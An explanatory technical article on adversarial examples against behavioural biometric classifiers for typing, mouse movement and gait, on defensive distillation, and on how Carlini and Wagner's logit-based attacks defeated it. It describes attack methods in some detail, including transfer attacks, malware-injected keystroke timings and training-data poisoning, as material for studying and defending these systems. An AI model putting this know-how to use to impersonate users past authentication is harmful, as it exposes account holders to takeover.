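# Defensive distillation and adversarial training for behavioural biometric classifiers

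## What is a behavioural biometric classifier, and how can it be fooled?

A behavioural biometric is a pattern in how a person acts, such as typing rhythm, gait or mouse movement, that a computer can use to recognise that person. A behavioural biometric classifier is a program that takes a recording of behaviour and decides whose it is, or whether it comes from the person the user claims to be. A typing check can run alongside an ordinary password or throughout an online exam, and it needs no hardware beyond the keyboard. In June 2025, however, *Keystroke Dynamics*, by Shadman, Wahab and colleagues, still described real-world use as limited.

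Many of these classifiers are now neural networks. An attacker who can work out how a neural network's output responds to its input can often find a small change to the input that flips the decision. Defensive distillation and adversarial training both train a network to resist such changes. Distillation trains a network on the softened class probabilities of an earlier one, while adversarial training adds computed attacks to the training data. Both methods change only how the network learns, but an attacker's options also depend on the software that turns raw behaviour into numbers before they reach the network.

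### From key events to a decision

When someone types a ten-character password on a system that also checks typing rhythm, the keyboard reports when each key is pressed and released, in milliseconds. Suppose the first key is pressed at 0 and released at 95, and the second is pressed at 140 and released at 230. The hold times, meaning how long each key stays down, are 95 and 90 milliseconds. The flight time, from releasing the first key to pressing the second, is 45 milliseconds. Flight time is negative when a quick typist presses the next key before releasing the previous one. The interval from press to press is 140 milliseconds, and the interval from release to release is 135.

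Every attempt at a fixed password yields the same number of intervals, so the system can arrange them in a list, called a feature vector. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a password of *n* characters by 6*n* − 6 timings, or 54 for the ten-character password.

Free text, where the user types something different each time, calls for a sequence instead. In *TypeNet*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020) turned each keystroke into a row of five numbers: the hold time, the flight time, the press-to-press and release-to-release intervals, and the key code. They expressed times in seconds and divided the key code by 255, so that nearly every value lies between 0 and 1. A recurrent network then reads the rows in order, carrying information forward, and outputs an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that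 represents the whole sequence.

Acien and colleagues trained the network on pairs of sequences from 68,000 people. If *d* is the distance between the two embeddings in a pair, the training loss is *d*²/2 when one person typed both sequences and max(0, α − *d*)²/2 when two people did, with the margin α set at 1.5. Lowering the loss therefore pulls one person's samples together and pushes different people's samples apart. At login the network embeds the new sample *x* and compares it with the *G* samples that the user typed at enrolment:

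s(*x*) = (1/*G*) · Σ ‖f(*x*_g) − f(*x*)‖

Here f is the network, *x*_g is an enrolled sample and s is the average distance. The system accepts the login if s(*x*) falls below a threshold τ.

Other networks compute a raw score, or logit, for each class and convert the logits into probabilities. The classes are either "genuine user" and "impostor" or the individual enrolled people. Both types of network compute the score from the timings using differentiable operations, so anyone with a copy of the network can calculate whether raising or lowering each input number would bring the score closer to acceptance.

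### Mouse movement and gait as inputs

A mouse log is a list of cursor positions and times. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mouse Dynamics for User Authentication by Machine Learning*, reduced it to speed by dividing the distance between neighbouring points, √((xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)² + (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²), by the time step. They then cut the resulting sequence into segments for the network. Segments of one or two seconds allow a quick decision but contain little behaviour, while segments of thirty seconds or more take too long for real-time use. Speed alone leaves out the direction of movement. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving behavior based authentication against adversarial attack using XAI*, kept direction by recording horizontal and vertical velocity separately, over ten consecutive movements per login.

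Gait reaches a classifier by two quite different routes. With a camera, software finds the walker in each frame, removes the background and leaves a silhouette, a mask with 1 for body and 0 for everything else. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition*, list silhouettes as the most popular gait data of the previous twenty years. Averaging them over a walking cycle gives the gait energy image:

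G(*x*, *y*) = (1/*T*) · Σ B_t(*x*, *y*)

where B_t is the silhouette in frame *t* and *T* is the number of frames. The trunk comes out bright because it fills the same pixels throughout, and the swinging arms and legs come out grey. The average is cheap to process and tolerates a few bad silhouettes, at the cost of fine motion.

The other approach uses accelerometers and gyroscopes, in a phone or strapped to the body. These produce a continuous stream of data, which the system cuts into windows, each a table with a row for each time step and a column for each sensor axis. In *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (2026), Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues cut or padded every sequence of touch and motion data from people handling their phones to 50 steps. The sensor's position makes a large difference to the error rate. In *Security, Privacy,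 and Usability in Continuous Authentication* (2021), Baig and Eskeland summarise one experiment in which the equal error rate was 5% with the sensor on the ankle, 7.3% in a pocket, 10% on the arm and 13% on the hip.

### Verification, identification and error rates

Verification compares a sample with one claimed identity, as at a login. Identification compares it with everyone in a gallery, as when an operator wants to know which of several hundred known people just walked past a camera. For identification, researchers usually report the share of samples for which the right person ranks first.

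Verification needs two figures, because it can go wrong in two ways. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it refuses. Suppose a distance-based system faces 100 genuine attempts and 1,000 impostor attempts. The figures here are invented:

| Threshold τ | Genuine attempts refused | False rejection rate | Impostor attempts accepted | False acceptance rate |
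|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (strict) | 12 of 100 | 12% | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.6 | 5 of 100 | 5% | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.8 (loose) | 1 of 100 | 1% | 140 of 1,000 | 14% |

The two rates are equal at τ = 0.6, where the equal error rate is 5%. This single number is convenient for comparing systems. TypeNet reached 4.8% on 1,000 people it had not seen in training, using five enrolment samples per person and 50 keystrokes per sample.

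Few operators would run a system at the threshold that gives the equal error rate. In the *KVC-onGoing* typing benchmark (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), the best entry had an equal error rate of 3.33% on desktop keyboards and 3.61% on phones. At a threshold strict enough to admit only 1% of impostors, the lowest false rejection rates were 11.96% on desktop keyboards and 17.44% on phones. These figures use one threshold for everybody. The benchmark also scores systems with a separate threshold for each person, which allows for individual habits but complicates deployment. *UserBoost* (2024), a paper on smartwatch payments, instead sets the threshold so that no genuine user is turned away, then counts the impostors who get through.

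People's behaviour also drifts. Parkinson and colleagues had 85 participants type 40 passwords once a week for eight weeks and tested four matching methods. Depending on the method, equal error rates were 14.6% to 27.2% when enrolment and login fell in the same week, and 25.5% to 37.1% when login came seven weeks later. An operator can ask users to enrol again or loosen the threshold, but a looser threshold also accepts a wider range of inputs from an attacker.

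### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input computed to make a classifier err, usually by a small change to a real input. More exactly, let C be the classifier, *x* a real input and *y* the correct decision, with C(*x*) = *y*. Then *x*′ is an adversarial example for *x* if

C(*x*′) ≠ *y*,  ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε  and  *x*′ ∈ V.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker is assumed to make. V is the set of inputs that the sensor and its software could produce.

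A budget means little without a norm, the rule for measuring the size of the change. With a budget of ε = 10 milliseconds on the 54 password timings, every timing may shift by up to 10 milliseconds under the maximum norm. The Euclidean norm instead limits the square root of the summed squared shifts to 10 milliseconds, so a change spread evenly over all 54 timings can shift each one by only about 1.4 milliseconds.

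The set V matters because behavioural features depend on one another. In the login above, the press-to-press interval of 140 milliseconds is the sum of the hold time of 95 milliseconds and the flight time of 45. An attack that changes all three independently can produce a vector that would fool the network in a simulation but that no sequence of key events, whether typed by hand or by machine, could generate.

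An attacker who has a copy of the network usually finds *x*′ by following the gradient of the score, either in one step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or in many steps with projected gradient descent (PGD).

The requirement that changes be small comes from image recognition, where a small ε keeps the alteration invisible to a human viewer. Behavioural data rarely have such a viewer. Tan, Iacovazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics*, plotted mouse trajectories from three users and pointed out that visual inspection does not reveal whose they are. Qin and colleagues argue that the attacker's input need not resemble the attacker's usual behaviour, since it only has to pass as the genuine user's. For an impostor at a login, the limit ε is therefore often an assumption that makes the problem tractable, and a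 network that withstands every change within ε may still accept an input that differs by much more. The limit is realistic when something else keeps the attacker near the starting point, such as a second detector or the difficulty of moving in an unfamiliar way.

### What the attacker wants and knows

The definition covers two opposite aims. In impersonation, an impostor wants the system to accept a false claim of identity. The unmodified input has s(*x*) above τ, and the attacker looks for an *x*′ with s(*x*′) below it. In avoidance, a person whom the system would recognise wants it to fail. At a login this only locks them out, but it makes sense where recognition works against the person, as with cameras that identify people by their walk, or with the forensic use of typing that Stragapede and colleagues describe, in which investigators link several accounts to one typist. Robustness to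 impersonation does not guarantee robustness to avoidance, because the attacks push the score in opposite directions and start from different people's data. For impersonation, the useful measure is the attack rejection rate, the share of attack samples that the system refuses.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker sees at most the outputs, but that can be enough. Lahrech and colleagues cite a black-box attack that got past deployed authentication systems up to 93% of the time after as few as 100 queries.

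Tan and colleagues assumed an attacker with even less access. Malware on the victim's computer records mouse movements, but the classifier runs on a remote server and the attacker never sees its decisions. The attacker can still use a transfer attack, which is computed on one model and used against another. The attacker trains a surrogate model to distinguish the victim's recorded movements from other people's, applies a gradient attack to the surrogate, and sends the result to the real system. Tan and colleagues compared this with training a generator to imitate the victim's movements. Imitation often worked better, unless the attacker had correctly guessed the target's architecture.

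An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and aimed at the defended model. In Qin and colleagues' work, for example, the defence is a filter that passes only some of the ten mouse movements to the classifier. An attacker who knows the classifier but not the filter may waste effort on a movement that the filter discards, whereas an adaptive attacker works only on movements that the filter keeps. Testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it therefore makes it look stronger than it is.

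An attacker can also poison the training data, as Lahrech and colleagues did by planting a trigger pattern in it. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy, lists poisoning separately from attacks on a finished model. Neither defensive distillation nor adversarial training is designed to stop poisoning.

### Why zero-effort error rates say little about attackers

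All the equal error rates above come from impostors who do not try to imitate anyone. Researchers take one participant's ordinary typing or walking and submit it under another participant's name. *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (2020) calls this a zero-effort attack and treats it as a measure of how often an impostor succeeds by chance, as a stranger might with a phone left on a train.

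The false acceptance rate in such a test is an average. With *n* users it is

(1/(*n*(*n* − 1))) · Σ P(*v*'s own sample passes as *u*),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different users *u* and *v*. A deliberate attacker needs only one input that passes, and can search for it. Suppose the network accepts a region of the input space where nobody naturally types. No zero-effort impostor ever lands there, so the region adds nothing to the false acceptance rate, yet a gradient attack can walk straight into it. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (2009) discusses a related case, the "wolf", a single input that matches many people's templates and so beats the average against all of them.

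Skilled forgers can produce a much higher error rate than unskilled ones. In *Biometric Authentication Revisited* (2006), Ballard, Monrose and Lopresti tested a handwriting system on 50 people. When they used other people's ordinary writing as the forgeries, the equal error rate was 5.5%. Untrained participants who tried to copy a target raised it only to 6.0% after seeing the finished writing, and to 7.9% after watching it appear in real time. The researchers then chose nine people with some talent for forgery and gave them less than two hours of training and practice, and the rate rose to 20.6%. Many of those forgeries imitated the easiest targets, but correcting for that lowered the rate only to 20.0%. A program that combined fragments of the target's other writing raised the rate to 27.4%, using about seven samples per forgery.

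In *Making Impostor Pass Rates Meaningless*, Rahman, Balagani and Phoha (2011) forged typing samples from the timings of 50 to 200 stolen keystrokes, less than two lines of an email. The systems they attacked accepted up to 87.75% of the forgeries, but fewer than 11% of zero-effort impostors, who don't try to imitate the user's typing.

Some deliberate attacks, however, gain little over zero-effort attempts. *WACA* (2018), which describes a system that checks typing through a wearable device, reports that imitators who knew about the system did no better than zero-effort impostors, and that machine-generated fake data did only slightly better. The results for Ballard and colleagues' untrained copyists also suggest that casual human imitation often adds little. The gain from a deliberate attack depends on the system and the attack, and cannot be inferred from the zero-effort figure.

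None of these forgeries is an adversarial example in the strict sense. Ballard and Rahman and their colleagues made synthetic forgeries without using gradients, and these pass because they resemble the genuine user. An adversarial example exploits a particular network's decision boundary and may not resemble any user. Training a network to ignore small perturbations addresses adversarial examples, but there is no obvious reason for it to help against forgeries, since a good forgery falls in the same region as the genuine user's samples.

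### Performing the attack or injecting it

After computing an input that would fool the classifier, an attacker must still deliver it. In image recognition experiments, the researcher feeds the altered file directly to the network. With a behavioural classifier, the attacker may have to perform the computed movement in person, and will do so imperfectly.

In their tests, Qin and colleagues assumed an attacker who has full access to the classifier but must move the mouse by hand, and who can learn only one of the ten movements in a login. They trained ten attack models, one for each movement, and kept the one that got past the classifier most often. To simulate an unsteady hand, they added random noise to the computed movement, at a level they took from research on people following a moving target with a cursor. With this noise, an input that passes only if the attacker reproduces it exactly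 is useless, so the attack shifts towards features where the classifier accepts a wide range of values. By the same reasoning, a classifier that accepts only a narrow range of values where the genuine user is consistent gives the attacker fewer values to aim for.

Malware on a computer can inject key or mouse events with whatever timings its author chose, avoiding the imprecision of human movement. The only loss is from rounding. For example, the typing data behind TypeNet have timestamps in whole milliseconds, so any finer adjustment disappears. But the attacker first needs enough access to place the malware between the sensor and the classifier.

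This access is harder to get for filmed gait. A walker can change pace, posture or clothing in front of the camera, and anyone who can tamper with the video feed can alter frames. But the gait energy image exists only inside the recognition software, which makes it by extracting silhouettes from the frames and averaging them. An experiment that adds a perturbation directly to that image therefore assumes that the attacker is already inside the system or can find frames whose silhouettes average to the altered image.

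## How does defensive distillation work?

Distillation began as a way to make neural networks smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted the accuracy of a very large network, or of several networks averaged together, without the computation needed to run them for many users. They trained the large network, now usually called the teacher, and then trained a small one, the student, to reproduce its outputs. Later that year, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used the same procedure with a student as large as its teacher, to make the student resist adversarial examples.

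### Soft labels and temperature

A training label normally names only one class, but a trained network also gives some probability to the wrong classes. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network reading handwritten digits may give one 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. But such small probabilities have almost no effect on the training loss, so a student network would learn little from them.

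Hinton and colleagues' remedy was to raise the softmax temperature, the number T by which the network divides its logits before converting them to probabilities. If the logits for N classes are z₁ to z_N, the probability of class *i* is

F_i(*x*) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_l exp(z_l/T)

Networks ordinarily use T = 1. As T rises, the probabilities become more even and approach 1/N. If a typing classifier gives a logit of 4 to "genuine user" and 0 to "impostor", the probability of "genuine user" is 98.2% at T = 1, 59.9% at T = 10 and 51.0% at T = 100. Changing the temperature of a trained network doesn't change the order of the classes, so it never changes the network's decision.

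The student is trained at the same high temperature as the teacher, then used at T = 1. If the teacher gives class *i* the probability p_i and the student gives it q_i, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit z_i is (q_i − p_i)/T. At high temperatures, if both sets of logits average zero, this is close to (z_i − v_i)/(NT²), where v_i is the teacher's logit and N is the number of classes. Training then amounts to matching the student's logits to the teacher's.

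On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 test errors and a large one made 67. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the small network to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. In speech recognition, a network trained on 3% of the data reached 44.5% accuracy with hard labels and 57.0% with soft ones. A network trained on all the data with hard labels reached 58.9%. The soft labels came from a model trained on the whole training set, so they carried information from the missing 97%.

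### The defensive algorithm

Papernot and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Train a teacher network F on the ordinary hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run F on every training sample *x*, still at T, and record the probabilities F(*x*).
3. Train a second network Fᵈ, with the same architecture and at the same T, using F(*x*) as the labels.
4. Set the temperature of Fᵈ to 1 and put it into use.

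The student's training loss, averaged over the samples, is

L = −Σ_i F_i(*x*) · log Fᵈ_i(*x*)

With a hard label, every term except the one for the correct class would be zero. With a soft label, all the classes contribute.

Defensive distillation doesn't require the defender to compute attacks. The defender trains two networks instead of one, but the student runs as fast as an undefended network. The method needs an output with a temperature, such as a softmax, so a network like TypeNet, which compares distances between embeddings, would first need a classification layer.

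This loss is lowest when Fᵈ(*x*) equals F(*x*) on every sample, so a perfectly trained student would reproduce its teacher. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that real training uses finite data and only approximates the best solution. The case for the second round of training therefore rests on their experiments, in which the student behaved better under attack than the teacher.

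### The two claimed benefits

The first claimed benefit is smaller gradients. An attacker who works from the probabilities needs to know how each one changes with each input feature x_j. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂F_i/∂x_j = (1/T) · F_i · (∂z_i/∂x_j − Σ_l F_l · ∂z_l/∂x_j)

Papernot and colleagues conclude that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks all these derivatives, because of the factor 1/T and because the logits are divided by T inside the exponentials. They suggest that training at a high temperature builds the lower sensitivity into the weights, where it remains after T is set back to 1.

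They say this last step needs more formal analysis, but the first step isn't true in general either. With two classes, the derivative is *p*(1 − *p*)/T times the derivative of the gap between the logits, where *p* is the probability of either class. For a gap of 4, *p*(1 − *p*)/T is 0.018 at T = 1 and 0.024 at T = 10. Raising the temperature makes the probability more sensitive here because it moves the network away from near-certainty. The claim does hold for a network that is undecided to begin with.

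The second claimed benefit is smoother generalisation. Hard labels push a network towards full confidence on every training sample, even a badly written 7 that could pass for a 1. A soft label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1" preserves the ambiguity. Papernot and colleagues argue that the distilled network therefore fits individual samples less tightly and gives more consistent answers for similar inputs. They support this with a theorem from learning theory that a training method generalises if it minimises the training error and is stable, meaning that replacing one training sample barely changes the result. They concede that this does not prove that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one.

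How much soft labels could help a behavioural classifier depends on its classes. When a classifier identifies people by gait from among several hundred, a soft label can show which of them walk alike. Verification has only two classes, "genuine user" and "impostor", so the soft label is a single number that can show only how typical a sample is.

### A worked example with two classes

Take a verification network with these two classes and a training temperature of T = 10, which researchers later used on mouse movements. Let *g* be the logit for "genuine user" minus the logit for "impostor". The softmax then reduces to

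P(impostor) = 1 / (1 + exp(*g*/T))

Suppose the teacher's soft label for one of the user's own samples is 98.2% genuine. To match it at T = 10, the student needs *g*/10 = 4, where *g* is the gap between its two logits, so *g* must be 40. An ordinary network reaches the same confidence at T = 1 with a gap of 4. When the defender sets the student's temperature to 1, the gap stays at 40 and the impostor probability falls to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

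| Network | Logit gap *g* | T | P(impostor) | Change in probability per unit of *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Student in training | 40 | 10 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |
| Student in use | 40 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The gradient of the loss almost vanishes too. For the loss −log P(genuine) at T = 1, the derivative with respect to *g* is −P(impostor), or about −4 × 10⁻¹⁸ when *g* = 40. Likewise, an impostor's sample with *g* = −40 has a 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ probability of being genuine, which hardly changes when the input does.

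The logits, however, still respond to the input. Suppose that lengthening one hold time by 10 milliseconds lowers the gap between them by a tenth, from 4 to 3.6 in the ordinary network and from 40 to 36 in the student. The ordinary network's impostor probability rises from 1.8% to 2.7%, which gives an attacker a clear direction to follow. The student's rises from 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which looks like no change. If each gap keeps shrinking at its initial rate, both networks change their decision once the hold time is 100 milliseconds longer.

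Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this growth of the logits on MNIST. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an undistilled network and to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. At that temperature, 98.2% confidence in the two-class example requires a logit gap of 400, which makes the impostor probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ at T = 1. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reports that most of the small probabilities in their distilled networks rounded to zero in this way, and so did the gradients. Both papers present attacks that avoid this rounding problem and defeat the defence.

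### The original experiments

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, and trained a nine-layer network for each. CIFAR10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck.

The attack was the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA changes a few features by a large amount, so its perturbation budget is the number of features changed. On a typing vector, that would mean altering a handful of timings drastically and leaving the rest alone. To push an image towards a target class *t*, the attack computes how each output F_j responds to each pixel x_i and gives the pixel the score

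S_i = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

The score is zero if brightening the pixel would lower the target's output or raise the total for the other classes. Few pixels pass this test alone, so the attack scores them in pairs, adding their derivatives. A pixel with derivatives of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the others fails, as does one with −0.5 and −6, but together they pass with 4.5 and −5.9. The attack changes the best pair, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the network outputs *t* or the budget runs out. Against an undefended digit classifier, it succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

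JSMA can use either logits or probabilities as the outputs. According to Carlini and Wagner, the original attack used logits, but Papernot and colleagues told them that the distillation experiments used probabilities. This choice favoured the defence, because the probabilities stop responding to changes in the input when the logits grow large.

For each network, Papernot and colleagues took 100 images and tried to turn each one into all nine other classes, changing at most 112 features. The attack succeeded in the following shares of the 900 attempts:

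| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 40 | 0.45% | 9.34% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation at T = 1 made little difference on MNIST, and on CIFAR10 the attack succeeded slightly more often than it did against the undistilled network. Nearly all the protection came from raising the temperature. The gains level off at high temperatures, which Papernot and colleagues attribute to the class probabilities already being almost even. On CIFAR10, the highest class probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1 and 0.11 at T = 40. These averages are hard to reconcile with the logits that Carlini and Wagner measured on MNIST, because a network whose logits grow in proportion to T would still assign one class a high probability at T = 40.

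Distillation had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, the MNIST network fell from 99.51% to 99.05%, while the CIFAR10 network rose from 80.95% to 81.39%. The largest loss at any temperature was under 1.4 percentage points. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST defence at T = 100, it reached 99.1% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for their undistilled network.

Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients on the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. They read this as evidence of a smoother network. But they too computed in 32-bit arithmetic, and the worked example shows how enlarged logits alone can produce gradients this small.

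Their robustness measure, the average share of features that an attacker must change, has a related weakness. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20, but these figures reflect only the smallest changes that JSMA could find, and smaller ones may exist.

As a control, Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on labels that gave 0.9 to the correct class and the same small value to every other class. The JSMA attack still succeeded 86% of the time, compared with about 1% for the distilled network. The researchers concluded that the relative probabilities of the wrong classes matter. However, the control network was not trained at a higher temperature, so the distilled network's larger logits could also explain the difference.

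The follow-up paper *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) tested FGSM on MNIST with a budget of ε = 0.3 and pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time against the undistilled network and less than 1.5% of the time against the network distilled at T = 100. Neither JSMA nor FGSM was an adaptive attack. The original paper had argued that knowing about the defence would give an attacker no clear way to exploit it.

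By 2017, Papernot and McDaniel, two of the researchers who introduced defensive distillation, accepted that attackers could evade it. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they proposed a version that keeps both networks at T = 1. It runs the first network about 20 times on each training sample, switching off random neurons each time, and measures how much the logits vary. The second network has an additional class for outliers, and the more a sample's logits varied, the more of its label goes to that class. A login system could refuse samples assigned to this class. On MNIST, the new version classified 97.28% of normal images correctly, against 98.41% without the defence, and flagged fewer than 1% of them as outliers. It handled many attacks with small perturbations, but one optimisation-based attack still succeeded at some settings. Papernot and McDaniel called the evaluation preliminary.

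### Distillation from a robust teacher

Most recent work on distillation and robustness concerns a different method, adversarial distillation. The teacher, usually a large network, has already undergone adversarial training, and the student, usually smaller, trains on adversarial examples. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) traces the idea to Goldblum and colleagues, who used adversarial examples in the part of the distillation loss that compares the student with the teacher. In defensive distillation, the teacher has no special robustness and neither network trains on adversarial examples.

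A version from October 2026 shows how the newer method works. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, search for two altered copies of each training image, both within the perturbation budget. The search pushes the student's prediction on one copy, x_S, as far as possible from the teacher's prediction on the other, x_T. On x_T the teacher must remain at least as confident of the correct class as on the original image. The student then minimises

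L = 0.3 · KL(p_T(x_T) ‖ p_S(x_S)) + 0.7 · KL(p_T(x_S) ‖ p_S(x_S))

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Both terms train the student on the attacked image x_S.

Li and colleagues tested the result on CIFAR10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, under a budget of 8/255 of the pixel range. The teacher classified 54.33% of the attacked images correctly and the student 52.46%. A network of the student's size reached 48.04% with standard adversarial training and 0% with ordinary training. On unaltered images, the student scored 82.96%, compared with 95.28% for the ordinary network. This drop is much larger than defensive distillation's loss of about one point, but the student remained robust in white-box tests run directly on it.

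A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled several teachers into the same small architecture and measured accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR10. A teacher with 73.71% accuracy produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced one with 52.21%.

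*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) traces the difference to training images that a small network cannot learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about these images, the student can match it only by memorising noise, which attackers can exploit. An uncertain teacher's soft labels put less pressure on the student to memorise that noise. Across five distillation methods, students' accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.59% with a teacher that was uncertain about these images and 40.68% with a confident one.

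## Why did defensive distillation fail against adaptive attackers?

A distilled network's probabilities barely respond to the input, but its logits still do, so an attacker who has the weights can compute gradients from the logits. In July 2016, eight months after Papernot and colleagues introduced the defence, Carlini and Wagner broke it with a few changes to JSMA, the attack used in the original tests. A month later, they presented new attacks that succeeded on every image tested.

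### Repairing the original attack

JSMA fails on a distilled network's probabilities because the gradients round to zero. It fails on the logits because it gives equal weight to changes that matter and changes that don't. Raising the least likely class's logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability practically zero, while lowering the leading class's logit from 10 to 0 may flip the decision, but JSMA treats the two changes as equally important. It therefore rejects a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel would also raise the logits of very unlikely classes by 20. Distillation enlarges all the logits, which also enlarges these irrelevant differences.

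Carlini and Wagner solved both problems by dividing the logits Z by the training temperature before applying the softmax:

F̂(*x*) = softmax(Z(*x*)/T)

In the two-class example, dividing the student's logits by T = 10 reduces the gap between them from 40 back to 4. The impostor probability rises from 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ back to 1.8%, and the gradient is again large enough to follow. The attacker uses the rescaled network F̂ only to decide which pixels to change, then submits the altered image to the real network.

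The repaired attack also has a simpler rule for choosing a pixel *p*. Its score for target class *t* is

2 · ∂F̂_t/∂x_p − Σ_j ∂F̂_j/∂x_p

The probabilities always sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero and the second term vanishes. The attack therefore picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. Carlini and Wagner found that considering single pixels instead of pairs was 768 times more efficient.

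Against a distilled network on MNIST at T = 100, the repaired attack succeeded 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The original attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time. Against an ordinary network, the repaired attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that comparing the two networks this way is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. The results show no sign of the protection that the first tests had found, but they don't show that distillation weakens a network.

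### Attacking the logits directly

The attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* do without the softmax. The basic version searches for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + *c* · f(*x* + δ)

with

f(*x*′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(*x*′) − Z_t(*x*′), −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far the logit of the target class *t* falls below the highest other logit, and the constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The confidence term κ is the amount by which the target's logit must exceed all others before the attack can stop. At κ = 0, a tie is enough.

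In the two-class example, when an impostor's sample is attacked with "genuine user" as the target, f starts at 40 in the distilled network and at 4 in the ordinary one. A change to the input that narrows the logit gap by a tenth in both networks also lowers f by a tenth in both, so the attacker has a clear direction to follow in either. If distillation only multiplied the logits by ten, dividing *c* by ten would give exactly the same search at κ = 0, and the defence would have no effect on this attack.

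Carlini and Wagner found a good *c* using 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps in each. They wrote the altered image as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) and searched over *w*, which kept every pixel between 0 and 1. An attacker could use the same kind of substitution to keep hold times between a plausible minimum and maximum.

The choice of loss mattered even without a defence. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of *f* on an ordinary MNIST network. The version based on logits reached a randomly chosen target class every time, while the same formula with probabilities in place of logits reached it only 44% of the time. The gradient of the standard training loss averaged about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the closest adversarial example, so no single value of *c* suited the whole search.

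The basic attack limits the Euclidean size of the change. A second version limits the number of changed pixels. It runs the basic attack, restores the original value of the pixel that contributed least, keeps that pixel fixed, and repeats until the attack fails. A third limits the largest change to any pixel by penalising only changes above a threshold, which it lowers step by step.

All three succeeded on every test image, against ordinary networks and against networks distilled at T = 100. The average changes needed to reach a randomly chosen class were as follows, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

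| Dataset | Measure of change | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST | Euclidean size | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | Largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR10 | Pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR10 | Euclidean size | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR10 | Largest change to a pixel | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where the changes needed to fool the classifier grew by 13% to 25%. Distillation helped somewhat more on CIFAR10, where two of the three measures of change grew by about 80%. But the largest change to a pixel was still only 0.023, about 6 of the 255 brightness levels, and the attack succeeded every time.

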